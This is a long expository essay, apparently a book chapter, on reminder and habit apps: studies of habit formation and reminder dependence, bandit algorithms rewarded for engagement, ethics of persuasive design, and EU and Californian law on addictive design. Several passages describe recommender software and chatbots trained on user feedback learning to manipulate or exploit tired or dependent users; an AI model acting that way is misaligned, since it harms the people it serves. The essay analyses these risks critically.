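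Habits take weeks to form. Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2009) followed 96 volunteers for 12 weeks as they tried to eat, drink or do something every day in the same situation, such as after breakfast. Each day, the volunteers rated how automatic the action felt. Of the 82 people who provided enough data, 62 had ratings that the researchers could fit with a curve that levels off.

### Reporting lunch by text message

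Stawarz, Cox and Blandford (2015), in *Beyond self-tracking and reminders*, tested whether reminders help a habit form. Stawarz describes the design in the slides *Health apps* (2015). For 28 days, 133 people were supposed to text the researchers what they had eaten for lunch. Some got a text reminding them, some used lunch itself as their cue, and the rest had no cue. In each group, some people also got a message confirming each report, to test whether positive reinforcement helped.

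In *Investigating the impact of adding plan reminders on implementation intentions* (Wicaksono, Hendley and Beale, 2019), reminders helped people repeat a texting task but hindered habit formation. People who used lunch as their cue came to find the texting more automatic, while the reminder groups had the lowest automaticity scores. The confirmation messages made no difference. A reward based on the number of reports would have favoured the reminders.

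Only 94 people finished, or about 16 in each of the six groups, and they rated their own automaticity. The researchers didn't measure whether people would have kept texting after day 28. Still, the result is a reason to doubt the usual design of habit apps. Stawarz and her colleagues reviewed 115 of them and found that 44% offered reminders but only 3% helped people build a routine. Yet in her survey of 971 British women on the contraceptive pill, 61% remembered it by making taking it part of a daily routine, while 5% used a reminder app.

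Wicaksono and colleagues tried a compromise. Their participants made an "if X happens, then I will do Y" plan for reporting their mood each day. Some got a reminder of the plan five or six hours before they were due to act, so they still had to notice X for themselves. Over four weeks, these reminders improved both compliance and memory of the plan, but the study was too small to measure automaticity.

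### People who stopped using a habit app

Renfree, Harrison and colleagues interviewed 16 current or former users of Lift, a habit-tracking app, for *Don't Kick the Habit* (2016). Five had used it for over a year, and the newest for three weeks. Each was working on between 3 and 15 behaviours, such as press-ups or meditation, and most said Lift had helped with some of them. The participants found reminders and streaks the most useful features. One had prayed for about 340 days in a row, largely to keep the streak going.

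All 16 participants had stopped using Lift, at least temporarily, and several said their new behaviours lapsed too. One put on weight after a morning routine slipped. Another, who was between jobs, said "it all kind of collapsed".

The interviews can't establish that losing the app caused these lapses. People often stopped using Lift when they moved house or changed jobs, which would disrupt exercise anyway. Some lapsed before they stopped using the app. One participant stopped opening it to avoid facing missed goals, then gave up the other behaviours too. But several participants blamed the loss of the app, and their account is consistent with the lunch experiment. Someone who prays to protect a streak may not come to pray automatically, even after 340 repetitions.

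### How many reminders are worth setting

Psychologists can calculate how many reminders a person needs, at least in the laboratory. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments on "intention offloading", which means using an external cue, such as a phone alert or a parcel by the front door, to prompt a later action.

In their main task, participants drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but have to remember to drag certain circles to a different side. If they rely on memory, each correct circle earns 10 points. They can instead set a reminder by moving a special circle next to the correct side as soon as it appears, but then it earns fewer points. The two strategies earn the same on average when a circle with a reminder is worth

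*v* = 10 × (accuracy from memory) / (accuracy with reminders)

Someone who gets 55% right from memory and 100% with reminders has a break-even value of 5.5 points. They should rely on memory if using a reminder earns 5 points and set reminders if it earns 6.

Most people switch to reminders too early. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, tested 164 people. Those without training got 65% right from memory and 97% with reminders. At that accuracy, reminders would have raised their scores only when each item remembered with them was worth more than 6.7 points, but on average they switched at 5.1. They chose reminders in about 8 of 16 rounds, while someone with their average accuracy should have done so in 6.

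One cause is low confidence in memory. Before the main task, these participants expected to get only 47% right from memory. Tsai and Gilbert (2025), in *Strategic reminder setting for time-based intentions*, similarly found that people's use of timed reminders depended partly on whether they thought they needed them. People also avoid mental effort, and Gilbert and colleagues report that paying them for good performance reduces the excess but doesn't eliminate it.

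Ngai and Gilbert gave brief training to other participants, who predicted their score before each of five practice rounds and saw their real score afterwards. In the first experiment, trained participants switched 0.8 points too early, compared with 1.6 without training. In the second, with 416 people, the training didn't reduce the average overuse of reminders. It did bring individuals closer to their own best switching point, including those who had set too few reminders, and the average distance from that point fell from 2.4 to 2.0 points.

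A reminder app could easily offer similar feedback. If it sometimes withholds reminders in order to learn, it has a record of what each user does without them. It could ask users to guess how often they would remember to take a walk without a message, then show them how often they did.

These experiments put an explicit price on each reminder, though. A phone reminder takes a few seconds and perhaps causes some irritation, so the results don't show that people set too many in daily life.

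### When an expected reminder doesn't come

In *Let it go*, Dupre and Ball (2026) looked at what happens to memory when a trusted reminder is missing. They asked 320 students to sort strings of letters into words and non-words while remembering pairs such as DUNE and MANOR. When DUNE appeared, the student had to press the space bar and type MANOR.

In the first session, the reminder groups always saw the pairs on screen when they needed them. Before the second session, the researchers told one of these groups that reminders would certainly appear and the other that there was a 50% chance they would. They then withheld the reminders from about half of each group.

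Students who expected guaranteed reminders and got them were right 76% of the time. Those who expected them but didn't get them were right only 15% of the time, compared with 29% for students who had never had reminders. Students told to expect a 50% chance of reminders were right 21% of the time, which wasn't clearly worse than 29%.

Dupre and Ball call the drop below 29% suggestive, because the data fit a real difference only about three times as well as no difference. They have stronger evidence that trusted reminders change what people think about. While the students waited, the researchers occasionally asked what they were thinking about. Students who were sure they would get a reminder were thinking about the word pairs roughly 15% of the time, compared with about 40% for those without reminders.

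This doesn't mean that reminders damage memory in general. Gilbert and colleagues describe an experiment in which people made to use reminders remembered just as well without them afterwards, at least in the short term. The two findings are compatible, since people may put less effort into remembering what a reminder covers and still be able to remember other things. The long-term effects are less certain. Setionago (2026), in *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills*, reports newer research suggesting that people who rely on reminders get less chance to learn to remember unaided.

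### Sixty days with reminders and sixty without

A learning algorithm can favour reminders that users come to depend on, even if nobody intends it to. Mei, an invented office worker, wants to do back exercises every evening. Before she installs an app, she does them on 12 evenings out of 60. The app can either buzz at eight o'clock with "Do your exercises now" or remind her at lunchtime of her plan to exercise straight after brushing her teeth. She uses the app for 60 days and then stops.

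| Reminder | Evenings with exercise, days 1–60 | Evenings with exercise, days 61–120 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening buzz | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Lunchtime plan | 39 | 33 | 72 |

The buzz gets Mei to exercise more often while the app is running, but she returns to her old level afterwards. The lunchtime message is easier to forget, so it works less well at first, but it leaves her with a habit. Software rewarded for each evening of exercise would choose the buzz, because it leads to 48 evenings rather than 39.

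Making the software plan further ahead wouldn't help. It records no rewards after day 60, so it can't learn that the buzz has no lasting effect. As in the office example, dependence could even make the buzz look more effective, because Mei would do less on the evenings when the software didn't send it.

The best choice depends on how likely Mei is to keep the app. Suppose she keeps it for the second 60 days with probability *p*, and each reminder goes on working as well as before. The expected totals are:

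buzz: 48 + 48*p* + 12(1 − *p*) = 60 + 36*p*

plan: 39 + 39*p* + 33(1 − *p*) = 72 + 6*p*

The buzz is better only if *p* is above 0.4. If Mei is like the 71% of health-app users who reportedly stop within about 90 days, the plan is better. If she will use the app for years, she loses little by depending on it.

### Planned breaks from reminders

Researchers have to stop the reminders and keep measuring to fill in the table's third column with real data. PEARL's step counts and myBPmyLife's six-month results come from periods when messages were still arriving, so they can't show how much of any gain would have lasted after the messages stopped.

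Allcott and colleagues paid people to use their phones less, and kept measuring their use after the payments ended. About a third of the reduction remained over the next three weeks, and about a fifth over the three weeks after that. A follow-up of only a few days would have made the effect look more lasting than it was.

An app company could test this by randomly assigning users to different reminder policies, stopping all reminders after 60 days, and continuing to record behaviour for another 60. Each policy's score would be the total amount of the desired behaviour over both periods. Counting only the second period would leave out what people gained while the reminders lasted. Scoring by the share of the gain that remains would also be misleading, because a reminder that added only one evening would get 100% if that gain lasted.

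This test produces one result per person after four months, which is too slow to guide each message, but it could show which of two policies to keep. If the share of days on which people exercise has a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points across people, the company would need roughly 140 people per policy to reliably detect a 10-point difference between the policies. Measurement also has to work without the app. A wristband or an electric toothbrush can keep recording, but if people have to log their own exercise, they may stop when the reminders do.

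Users should know about the break in advance so they can plan for it. Dupre and Ball's students had been promised reminders, so they may have performed poorly partly because their strategy of relying on them suddenly failed. A complete break would be unethical for medicines that are dangerous to miss, so researchers would need other evidence in those cases.

Researchers can also ask people about dependence directly. In a study of ChatGPT published in 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab measured emotional dependence, loneliness, time spent with other people and problematic use. They randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to report more dependence. But participants chose how long to use it, so people already prone to dependence may have used it more.

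Emotional attachment to a chatbot is different from needing a prompt to exercise, but a reminder trial could also measure dependence. Pausing the reminders would be a more reliable test than questionnaires alone, because people can misjudge what they can do without help, as they did in the circle-dragging experiments.

### When lasting reliance is reasonable

Many people use glasses or calendars for life and aren't expected to learn to do without them. Gilbert and colleagues make a similar case for reminders. In one of their experiments, people forgot about 45% of their intentions when relying on memory and about 5% when using reminders. They argue that an older person who refuses reminders to keep their memory sharp gives up a large and certain benefit to avoid a long-term harm that nobody has demonstrated.

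Some people use reminders too little. Gilbert and colleagues describe a study in which adults aged 65 to 84 were overconfident about their memory. They performed worse than younger adults even when both groups could set reminders, because they didn't set enough to make up the difference. Software rewarded only for what people do unaided would be wrong for them, because their continued use of an effective tool would count as a failure.

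Building a habit isn't always the right aim. Gardner (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, argues that a habit may be neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping up a change in behaviour. People have few chances to build a habit around a weekly injection or an irregular appointment, so a reliable, permanent alert may be better.

For many people with ADHD or memory problems, the purpose of a reminder tool is lasting support. The members of the ADHD community studied by Liu and colleagues relied on other people, routines and their surroundings as well as on apps, and they had difficulty keeping any support going. A break from reminders could harm them, and it would test whether they can manage without support, which may never have been their goal. They need a tool that keeps working for years and is easy to pick up again after a bad week. Liu and colleagues suggest judging such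 tools partly by how well people recover after a distraction and by the emotional strain they cause. By that standard, a streak that drops to zero after one missed day is a poor design, because it penalises people just when they need a reason to come back.

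## Letting users set the goal of their reminders

Some people want a reminder that teaches them a habit and then becomes unnecessary, while others want one they can rely on for life. Their behaviour doesn't show which they want, so several research groups have given users a direct say in the software's goal. Writers on the ethics of persuasion offer another reason to do this: even a reminder that gets good results can wrong its user if it serves someone else's goal or bypasses the user's judgement.

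### A break reminder for a tired user

Suppose two versions of an app on Tom's work laptop both learn from his typing that he gets tired at about half past three, and that he accepts far more suggestions then. One version suggests a short walk and earns a reward if he gets up. The other suggests relaxing with a video on the company's own site and earns a reward for every minute he watches.

Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, argues that persuasion requires an intention to change someone. Machines have no intentions, so a persuasive technology gets its intention from people: its designer, someone who gives it to another person, or a user who adopts it to change their own behaviour. If Tom installed the app to take more breaks, the walk reminder serves his intention, while the video reminder serves the company's. A mismatch between the designer's goal and the user's reason for installing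 the app is an obvious warning sign. Learning complicates this because neither company decided to target tired people; the tactic emerged from training the software on the reward each company chose.

Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander, who proposed eight ethical principles for persuasive technology in 1999, wouldn't accept that excuse. They hold designers responsible for every reasonably predictable outcome, and software rewarded for acceptance will predictably find the moments when people are least able to refuse. They also say designers must not misinform users, and must disclose their methods unless disclosure would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal. Designers should also never persuade people of anything the designers themselves wouldn't consent to be persuaded of. The walk app could meet these principles by telling Tom how it chooses its moments. The video app would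 probably fail the last one. The ban on misinforming users also rules out the diabetes trial's messages comparing patients with a group that didn't exist, even if those messages got people walking.

Thaler and Sunstein's test is whether a nudge makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Tom might enjoy the video at 3:35 and regret it at six, so the answer depends on when he judges. Sunstein later acknowledged that the test has no single answer when the nudge itself changes what people want, as the soothing messages did with Alice. The test also depends only on results, so tricking Tom into a walk would pass if he was glad afterwards that he took it.

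The legal scholar Karen Yeung focuses on the method. In 2017 she coined the term "hypernudge" for a nudge that software personalises and keeps adjusting, using data about its target and other people. Such a nudge is harder to notice than fruit placed at eye level in a canteen. Tom can't see that the app moved his prompt from two o'clock to half past three because he refused it less often then. Yeung doubts that consent at installation can justify influence that keeps changing. On this view, even the walk reminder is suspect unless Tom can inspect its timing and change it.

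Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation more narrowly, as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. Tiredness is such a weakness, but it is also the reason Tom needs a break. If the message says that his typing has slowed down and asks whether he would like a walk, the influence is not hidden. An equally open video message wouldn't be manipulation under this definition either, though it might still be bad for him.

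Christopher Burr, Nello Cristianini and James Ladyman (2018) study software whose reward depends on what the user does. Such software gets more reward by steering the user, whether or not the user benefits. The interaction can be a fair trade, a nudge, deception or coercion. Their account doesn't require anyone to intend or hide anything. It raises a problem for both versions of Tom's app, because even the walk app is rewarded when he gets up for a walk that does him no good.

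Designers can check for this by comparing when people accept breaks with when breaks help them. Suppose Tom accepts 30% of suggestions at eleven in the morning and 60% just before he goes home. A morning break raises his energy for the rest of the working day by 2 points out of 10, and a late one raises it by 0.1. Given how often he accepts, each morning suggestion adds 0.6 points on average and each late one adds 0.06. Software rewarded for acceptance would still choose the late suggestion, which he accepts more often because he is tired, even though late breaks barely help him.

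### A bandit with a separate goal for each user

Health apps usually give every user the same goal, such as more steps. Training a separate bandit on each person's own goal would be slow, because each person provides so little data. Mandyam, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Interventions with User-Defined Goals for Health Behavior Change*, solve this by separating what a message does from how much someone values the result. Their software pools everyone's data to predict outcomes such as step counts, then scores the predictions with each user's own reward:

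*r* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ

Each *U* scores one goal or preference, such as reaching a step target or getting few notifications. The weights *w*, which add up to 1, set how much each score counts. The software uses Thompson sampling, but puts each draw through the user's formula before comparing the options. It then updates the shared model with the real outcome.

Suppose the model predicts 8,000 steps with a message and 7,000 without. Two users each put a weight of 0.95 on progress towards their step target and 0.05 on not getting a message.

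| Step target | Score with message | Score with silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 | 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 = 0.715 | Message |
| 7,000 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 = 1 | Silence |

A bandit that maximised steps would send the message to both. If the second user raises the target to 10,000, the software can respond immediately, because the change affects the formula but not the model of messages' effects.

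Mandyam and colleagues proved that the total shortfall against the best possible choices grows roughly as *L* × *d* × √*N*, where *N* is the number of decisions across all users, *d* is the number of features in the model, and *L* is how sharply a user's score can change with the outcome. Apart from *L*, this matches the usual guarantee for a bandit with one shared goal. The proof doesn't cover all-or-nothing goals, such as counting a day as a success only if the user reaches 10,000 steps, because the score jumps at the threshold.

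In a simulation with 40 walkers, the method did better than both a bandit that maximised steps and separate bandits for each user. The first comparison is unfair to the step-maximising bandit, because the researchers scored every method on personal rewards, which that bandit wasn't trying to maximise. The comparison with separate bandits is more informative because it shows the benefit of sharing data between users.

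A second simulation used more real data. In an online survey, 209 people rated how well different kinds of encouragement would motivate them. Money was the most popular on average and notifications the least. The researchers matched these people with similar members of a gym chain from an earlier study of over 60,000 participants. Simulated gym visits were about the same whether the software took account of preferences, tried to maximise visits or chose at random. Respecting preferences therefore didn't reduce visits, but perhaps only because the kind of encouragement made little difference. Mandyam and colleagues suspect that people would stay longer with an app that respects their preferences. The simulation couldn't test this because simulated attendance didn't depend on people's preferences.

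In one variant, the weight on users' preferences fell steadily to zero over the four weeks, until only gym visits counted. This was meant to respect preferences while people were still learning to trust the software. In a real app, it would gradually undo the choice users thought they had made, and Susser and colleagues' objection to hidden influence would apply unless the app told them.

Users also have to express their goals as numbers, and Mandyam and colleagues note that many people would rather say they want to feel healthier. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for numerical goals by adapting an assistant to each user through simple feedback. They sort people's preferences into five groups: when the assistant may interrupt, which tasks matter most, how much it may do without asking, how it phrases things, and how it should adapt to different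 settings. In a study with 34 people, satisfaction and trust rose as the assistant adapted, but satisfaction is itself a rating and has the same weaknesses as other ratings when used as a reward.

Adjustable targets create another way to raise the reward without helping anyone. A person who walks 8,000 steps towards a target of 10,000 scores 0.8. If they lower the target to 8,000, the score rises to 1 even though they walk no further. Mandyam and colleagues' bandit doesn't plan ahead, so it has no incentive to get people to lower their targets. Software that plans ahead could learn to send messages that have this effect. Designers could check for this by randomly withholding messages from some users and comparing how often each group lowers its targets.

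### Adolescents choosing among policies

An app can offer users a few good options instead of asking them for a formula. In *Balancing Stakeholder Needs in Adolescent mHealth Personalization Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Li (2026) tested this for Grow It!, an app that gives young people daily challenges to practise ways of coping with difficult events. Adolescents tend to want short, fun challenges, while clinicians want them to practise many kinds of coping.

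Li used data from 317 people aged 16 to 25. The software took account of their tiredness, free time and motivation, and had five rewards: enjoyment, perceived usefulness, completion, willingness to return and variety of coping strategies. It found the best policy for each of many ways of weighting these rewards, without fixing the weights in advance. It then dropped any policy that another policy at least matched on every reward and beat on at least one.

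Either the adolescent or the app must still choose among these policies. Under "user choice", the app offers up to three kinds of challenge drawn from different policies, and the adolescent picks one. Under "expert priority", the app follows the policy with the highest combined score for completion, willingness to return and variety, which are the rewards Li assigned to clinicians. A mixed approach switches from user choice to expert priority after 12 completed challenges. The table shows averages for 1,000 simulated users over 28 days.

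| Measure | Random | User choice | Expert priority | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges completed | 66% | 80% | 75% | 76% |
| Enjoyment (0 to 11) | 4.36 | 5.62 | 5.16 | 5.38 |
| Perceived usefulness (0 to 7) | 2.53 | 3.17 | 2.79 | 3.04 |
| Variety (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

User choice did better than random selection on every measure, with little loss of breadth. Li also set a goal of five completed challenges for each type of coping. Simulated users reached an average of 94% of that goal with user choice and 97% with expert priority.

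However, more than half of the user-choice policy's lead over expert priority in completion comes from a bonus that Li added to it in the simulation. In the original data, completion was about 3 percentage points higher when people could choose a different challenge, and the bonus is about that size.

The simulated adolescents also chose almost at random. If they have a 90% chance of completing one challenge and a 60% chance of completing another, they pick the first only 57% of the time under Li's formula. Real adolescents might choose the easy, familiar challenge nearly every day, which would reduce variety much more. Li raises this possibility, but the simulation hardly tests it.

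"Expert priority" also didn't have experts choose the challenges, and two of its three rewards, completion and willingness to return, measure engagement. Li treated all challenges as equally useful for learning to cope, which a clinician probably wouldn't. The results are a good reason to run a trial that offers three options, but they don't show that adolescents choose better than clinicians.

### Revising a goal while scrolling

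People rarely go back to a settings page to update their goals when they change. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension that asks people about their goals while they watch YouTube Shorts. A user might ask to see more science facts or to avoid video-game clips. The extension turns each request into a short description of matching videos, and asks the user when it can't tell whether a video fits. It also suggests new preferences when someone dislikes a video, and periodically summarises what they have been watching.

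Compass then acts on the answers. If fewer than 6% of recent videos match something the user wants more of, it searches for such videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab to influence YouTube's algorithm. If that isn't enough, it puts matching videos straight into the feed. It also removes videos the user wants to avoid.

The researchers tested Compass with 15 people for 10 days. Eight used the full version, and seven had to open a separate page to change their preferences or realign the feed. Videos that people had asked to see more of made up 49.3% of the feed in the first group and 20.3% in the second. People in the first group refined their preferences 11.5 times each on average, while the second group made one refinement in total, and one of its members forgot that the extension existed.

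This is strong evidence, even in such a small sample, that people use controls more when the controls are presented to them. It is weaker evidence that reflection improved the feeds, because Compass also simulated far more viewing and inserted 107 videos itself, and the study can't separate those effects. Compass users felt more in control of their feeds, but their higher scores for purposeful scrolling and time well spent could be due to chance. The share of unwanted videos didn't differ significantly either.

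Like the Twitter survey, Compass asks people what they want to see, not whether they want to use the platform at all. If a reminder app copied this approach, someone could spend weeks improving the wording of their break reminders when they would be happier with none.

### When users loosen their own limits

HabitLab's users could also keep revising their choices, and over time they made things easier for themselves. But according to *Not Now, Ask Later*, they expected to go back to a stricter regime very soon.

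Some of these people may have fixed their habit, or found that the interventions didn't help. But someone who has finished with a tool has little reason to plan a return to its stricter settings. The timing of the choice probably matters too, because someone who chooses on arriving at Facebook is already acting partly on impulse. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, people set their daily limits in advance, and most kept them.

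An app can ask people to reconsider their limits if they let them lapse. Peña-Albert, Ingram and colleagues tried this in *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts* with Detox, an iPhone app that briefly blocks other apps when users scroll without a break for longer than a limit they set. Of 472 people who checked in daily, 252 had turned these blocks off or set the limit too high to trigger them.

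At their daily check-in, 138 of the 252 saw a prompt suggesting a one-minute block after ten minutes of scrolling. The other 114, the control group, saw no prompt. Among those who saw the prompt, 46% accepted it. The share of them who triggered a block on an average day rose from 29.7% to 58.5% in the following week, but fell to the control group's level within about a month.

The paper's headline effect, a gain of 36 percentage points over the control group, is only for the people who accepted. They had set shorter limits than those who refused before either group saw the prompt, so they were probably more motivated. Across everyone who saw the prompt, the gain works out to about 16 points, which is still substantial for a single question.

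It's less clear what the gain means. A block appears only when someone reaches their scrolling limit, so a person who accepts the suggestion and then always stops before reaching it looks as if they aren't using the feature. The decline over the month could include people like that as well as people who turned the blocks off. The study didn't report whether anyone spent less time on their phone.

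People's stated screen-time goals and regrets about scrolling didn't predict who would accept the prompt, but some of their behaviour in the app did. For example, people who accepted had chosen "Chill" as their goal for the day less often than those who didn't (15.6% of the time, against 26.2%). Peña-Albert and colleagues conclude that apps should pay more attention to behaviour than to stated preferences. That makes sense for predicting who will accept a prompt, but it is a poor way to decide what someone's goal should be, since a person who refuses may want to scroll less just as much but find it harder. People had also stated their goals when they installed the app, and some may have changed their minds by the time of the prompt.

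### Dividing the choice between users and experts

Tom knows whether he wants more energy in the evening or just a few minutes away from his desk, and how much he minds being interrupted. Experts are more likely than he is to know which kind of break works best, and that a message will lose its effect if he gets it every day. So it makes sense for him to choose the goal and the hours when the app may interrupt, and for experts to write and test the messages.

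Experts should have more say when a mistake could do serious harm. Someone with an eating disorder might set a dangerously low calorie target, and a bandit with user-defined goals would optimize for it. A doctor should set the range of safe targets, and the app should explain the limit openly. But experts can also demand too much of users. Kovacs and colleagues found that rotating HabitLab's interventions led more users to quit.

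The timing of a change to the goal may matter as much as who makes it. An app could apply a stricter goal immediately but wait until the next morning to apply a looser one, so that users can't lower a target just to get out of a walk they are about to miss. Switching reminders off should always work immediately, because a delay would keep interrupting someone who has refused them, which is closer to coercion than to help.

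Tom could therefore set his goal on a quiet morning and let the app learn when to remind him within the hours he allows. If he starts accepting more breaks but his energy doesn't improve, the app should ask him about the goal again, preferably at another quiet time rather than at half past three.

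## European and Californian rules on addictive design and notifications

Companies can let users like Tom set the goal of their reminders, or they can ignore what users want and optimise for visits. In 2026 the European Commission proposed two laws that would limit the latter, the KIDS Act on 17 September and the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. Neither is in force, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on both texts and may change them. Fernandes and Palumbo note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the part that creates duties.

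A law can restrict a feature, such as autoplay, or an effect, such as compulsive use. It can also restrict the objective, meaning the reward that a company trains its software to maximise. If the company only removes a forbidden feature, software that learns may find another way to earn the same reward.

### The KIDS Act proposal

Article 9 of the KIDS Act would forbid social media and video-sharing platforms to operate in ways intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) lists the article's examples, which include endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications designed to pull minors back, and schemes that make users return regularly or lose benefits, a description that fits streaks.

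The test therefore combines features with effects. The words "or likely" matter for software that learns. If a bandit algorithm learns to send gossip at 11 p.m. because that brings back 15-year-olds, the company can't defend itself by showing that nobody planned it.

Article 6 would bar children under 15 from opening their own accounts on platforms that pose a risk to them. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* that automated prompts to resume use are among the features that count as a risk. Parents could set up restricted accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds, with a limit of an hour a day.

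Article 10 comes closest to regulating the objective. Platforms would have to give most weight to what minors say they want to see, and switch off by default any recommendations based on signals such as how long they watch a video. Suppose Leila, who is 16, asks for videos about football tactics but watches prank videos to the end. By default, the platform would have to recommend football. It is less clear whether the article would affect when the platform sends her a notification, since choosing a time isn't the same as recommending a video.

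In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission already encourages platforms to favour users' stated preferences. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) calls the guidelines the first regulatory framework to separate these preferences from clicks and scrolling. KGI would also require recommenders to optimise for long-term user value, which it defines by people's considered, forward-looking preferences. Without that requirement, a company could rank videos by stated preferences and still choose between versions of its algorithm by how many teenagers come back.

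Article 10 would also make platforms evaluate their recommenders partly by mental-health outcomes. Large platforms have enough users to do this. Reliably detecting a wellbeing gain as small as the one in Allcott and colleagues' payment experiment would take about 1,900 people in each of two groups, which is a tiny share of Instagram's users but more than most health apps could recruit.

According to Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, the proposal covers social networks, video platforms, app stores, games, gaming platforms, AI companions and general chatbots, and places a few duties on makers of operating systems. It does not cover messaging services or, according to Wery (2026), in *KIDS Act*, specialised chatbots such as those in educational apps. The design duties protect everyone under 18, and a company must assume that a user is a minor until it has established otherwise.

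### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

The Digital Fairness Act has a much wider scope. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that it would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices and cover all dealings between businesses and consumers, even offline. Article 10 would ban deceptive or manipulative interfaces outright.

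The proposal clarifies that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that the rules on unfair practices protect. A false message that keeps someone in an app could therefore break the law even if they never buy anything. The diabetes trial's comparison with a group that didn't exist would be an obvious problem in a commercial app.

The proposal also recognises that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, not only because of age or disability. That could help a lonely user whose companion app makes them feel guilty for leaving. It seems less likely to help someone who is merely tired at half past three.

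Both proposals tie addictive design to compulsive or excessive use. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, reports that some of the Digital Fairness Act's restrictions would apply only to minors. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, complains that the Act is far too lenient on addictive mechanisms and unwanted emails.

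### Findings against TikTok and Meta

The Commission is already acting against addictive design under an existing law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken this law through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its recommender system. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how much time minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it.

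The LowSalt4Life 2 bandit receives a reward when a user opens the app. The same number of app opens can be a sign of progress in a salt programme and a warning sign on TikTok, so regulators can't judge a system from that measure alone.

The Commission also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It suggested effective breaks, including at night, and changes to the recommender. TikTok called the findings false and said it would contest them. In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram, which Moon (2026) reported in *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*. That headline overstates the finding, because the company can reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In late September, Galissaire still described the TikTok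 finding as preliminary.

These cases are based on effects, and the features are used as evidence. The Commission can also require a very large platform to explain its algorithms, so it could find out what reward the company used, even though the law doesn't prohibit any particular reward.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. All of the following must hold:

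- the technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision
- the person takes a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken
- the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else

A separate ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it has the same harm threshold. The act's recitals mention serious effects on health or finances, and harm that builds up over time.

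"Objective" here means an aim to distort behaviour, not the reward in a learning algorithm. Rewarding an algorithm when users open an app isn't in itself an aim to impair their judgement. But the ban also covers effects, so a company can break it without intending to. The Commission recognises in its guidelines that software can learn to manipulate people through training on human feedback, as the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues did.

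The harm threshold excludes most bad reminders. A message that guilts someone into five minutes of Spanish practice may meet some philosophers' definition of manipulation, but it hardly causes significant harm. A chatbot that encourages a dependent user to take drugs could easily meet the threshold.

### California's SB 976

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, defines an addictive feed mainly by how it works, as a stream of users' posts or videos that the platform selects using information about the viewer. Platforms need a parent's consent to show such feeds to minors. They also need consent to send minors notifications between midnight and 6 a.m., or between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. on weekdays from September to May.

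Fixed hours are easy to check, but they don't change what the software is optimized for. A bandit rewarded for visits would learn to send its most tempting message at 3:05 p.m. or just before midnight. The limits still protect sleep and lessons, which may be enough to justify them.

Federal judge Edward Davila blocked the notification limits in December 2024, partly because other companies could still send similar alerts. A sports site could report a team's victory at an hour when Facebook couldn't. But on 5 August 2026 Davila refused to block the feed rules in a case brought by Meta, TikTok and YouTube. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his reasoning that the American constitution protects moderation as speech when it expresses a value judgement, such as a decision to ban posts about self-harm. A feed that shows cat videos because an algorithm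 predicts the user will watch them expresses no such judgement and is "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests.

The comparison is too generous to these feeds, because the Twitter audit found that people don't always want to see what they engage with. Davila's argument doesn't depend on engagement reflecting what people want, since a prediction of behaviour can lack a message even if it doesn't. But the argument might not extend to a platform that deliberately ranks compassionate posts higher, which is closer to a value judgement.

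Meta asked a higher court for relief, arguing that it would otherwise "have to fundamentally transform its services" (MediaPost, *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions*, 2026). California replied in October that personalised feeds are habit-forming and harm children (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026). The appeal was still open in early November. TikTok already sets a 60-minute daily default for under-18s, so the law's parental consent requirement changes more there than its one-hour default does (Rijo, *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*, 2026).

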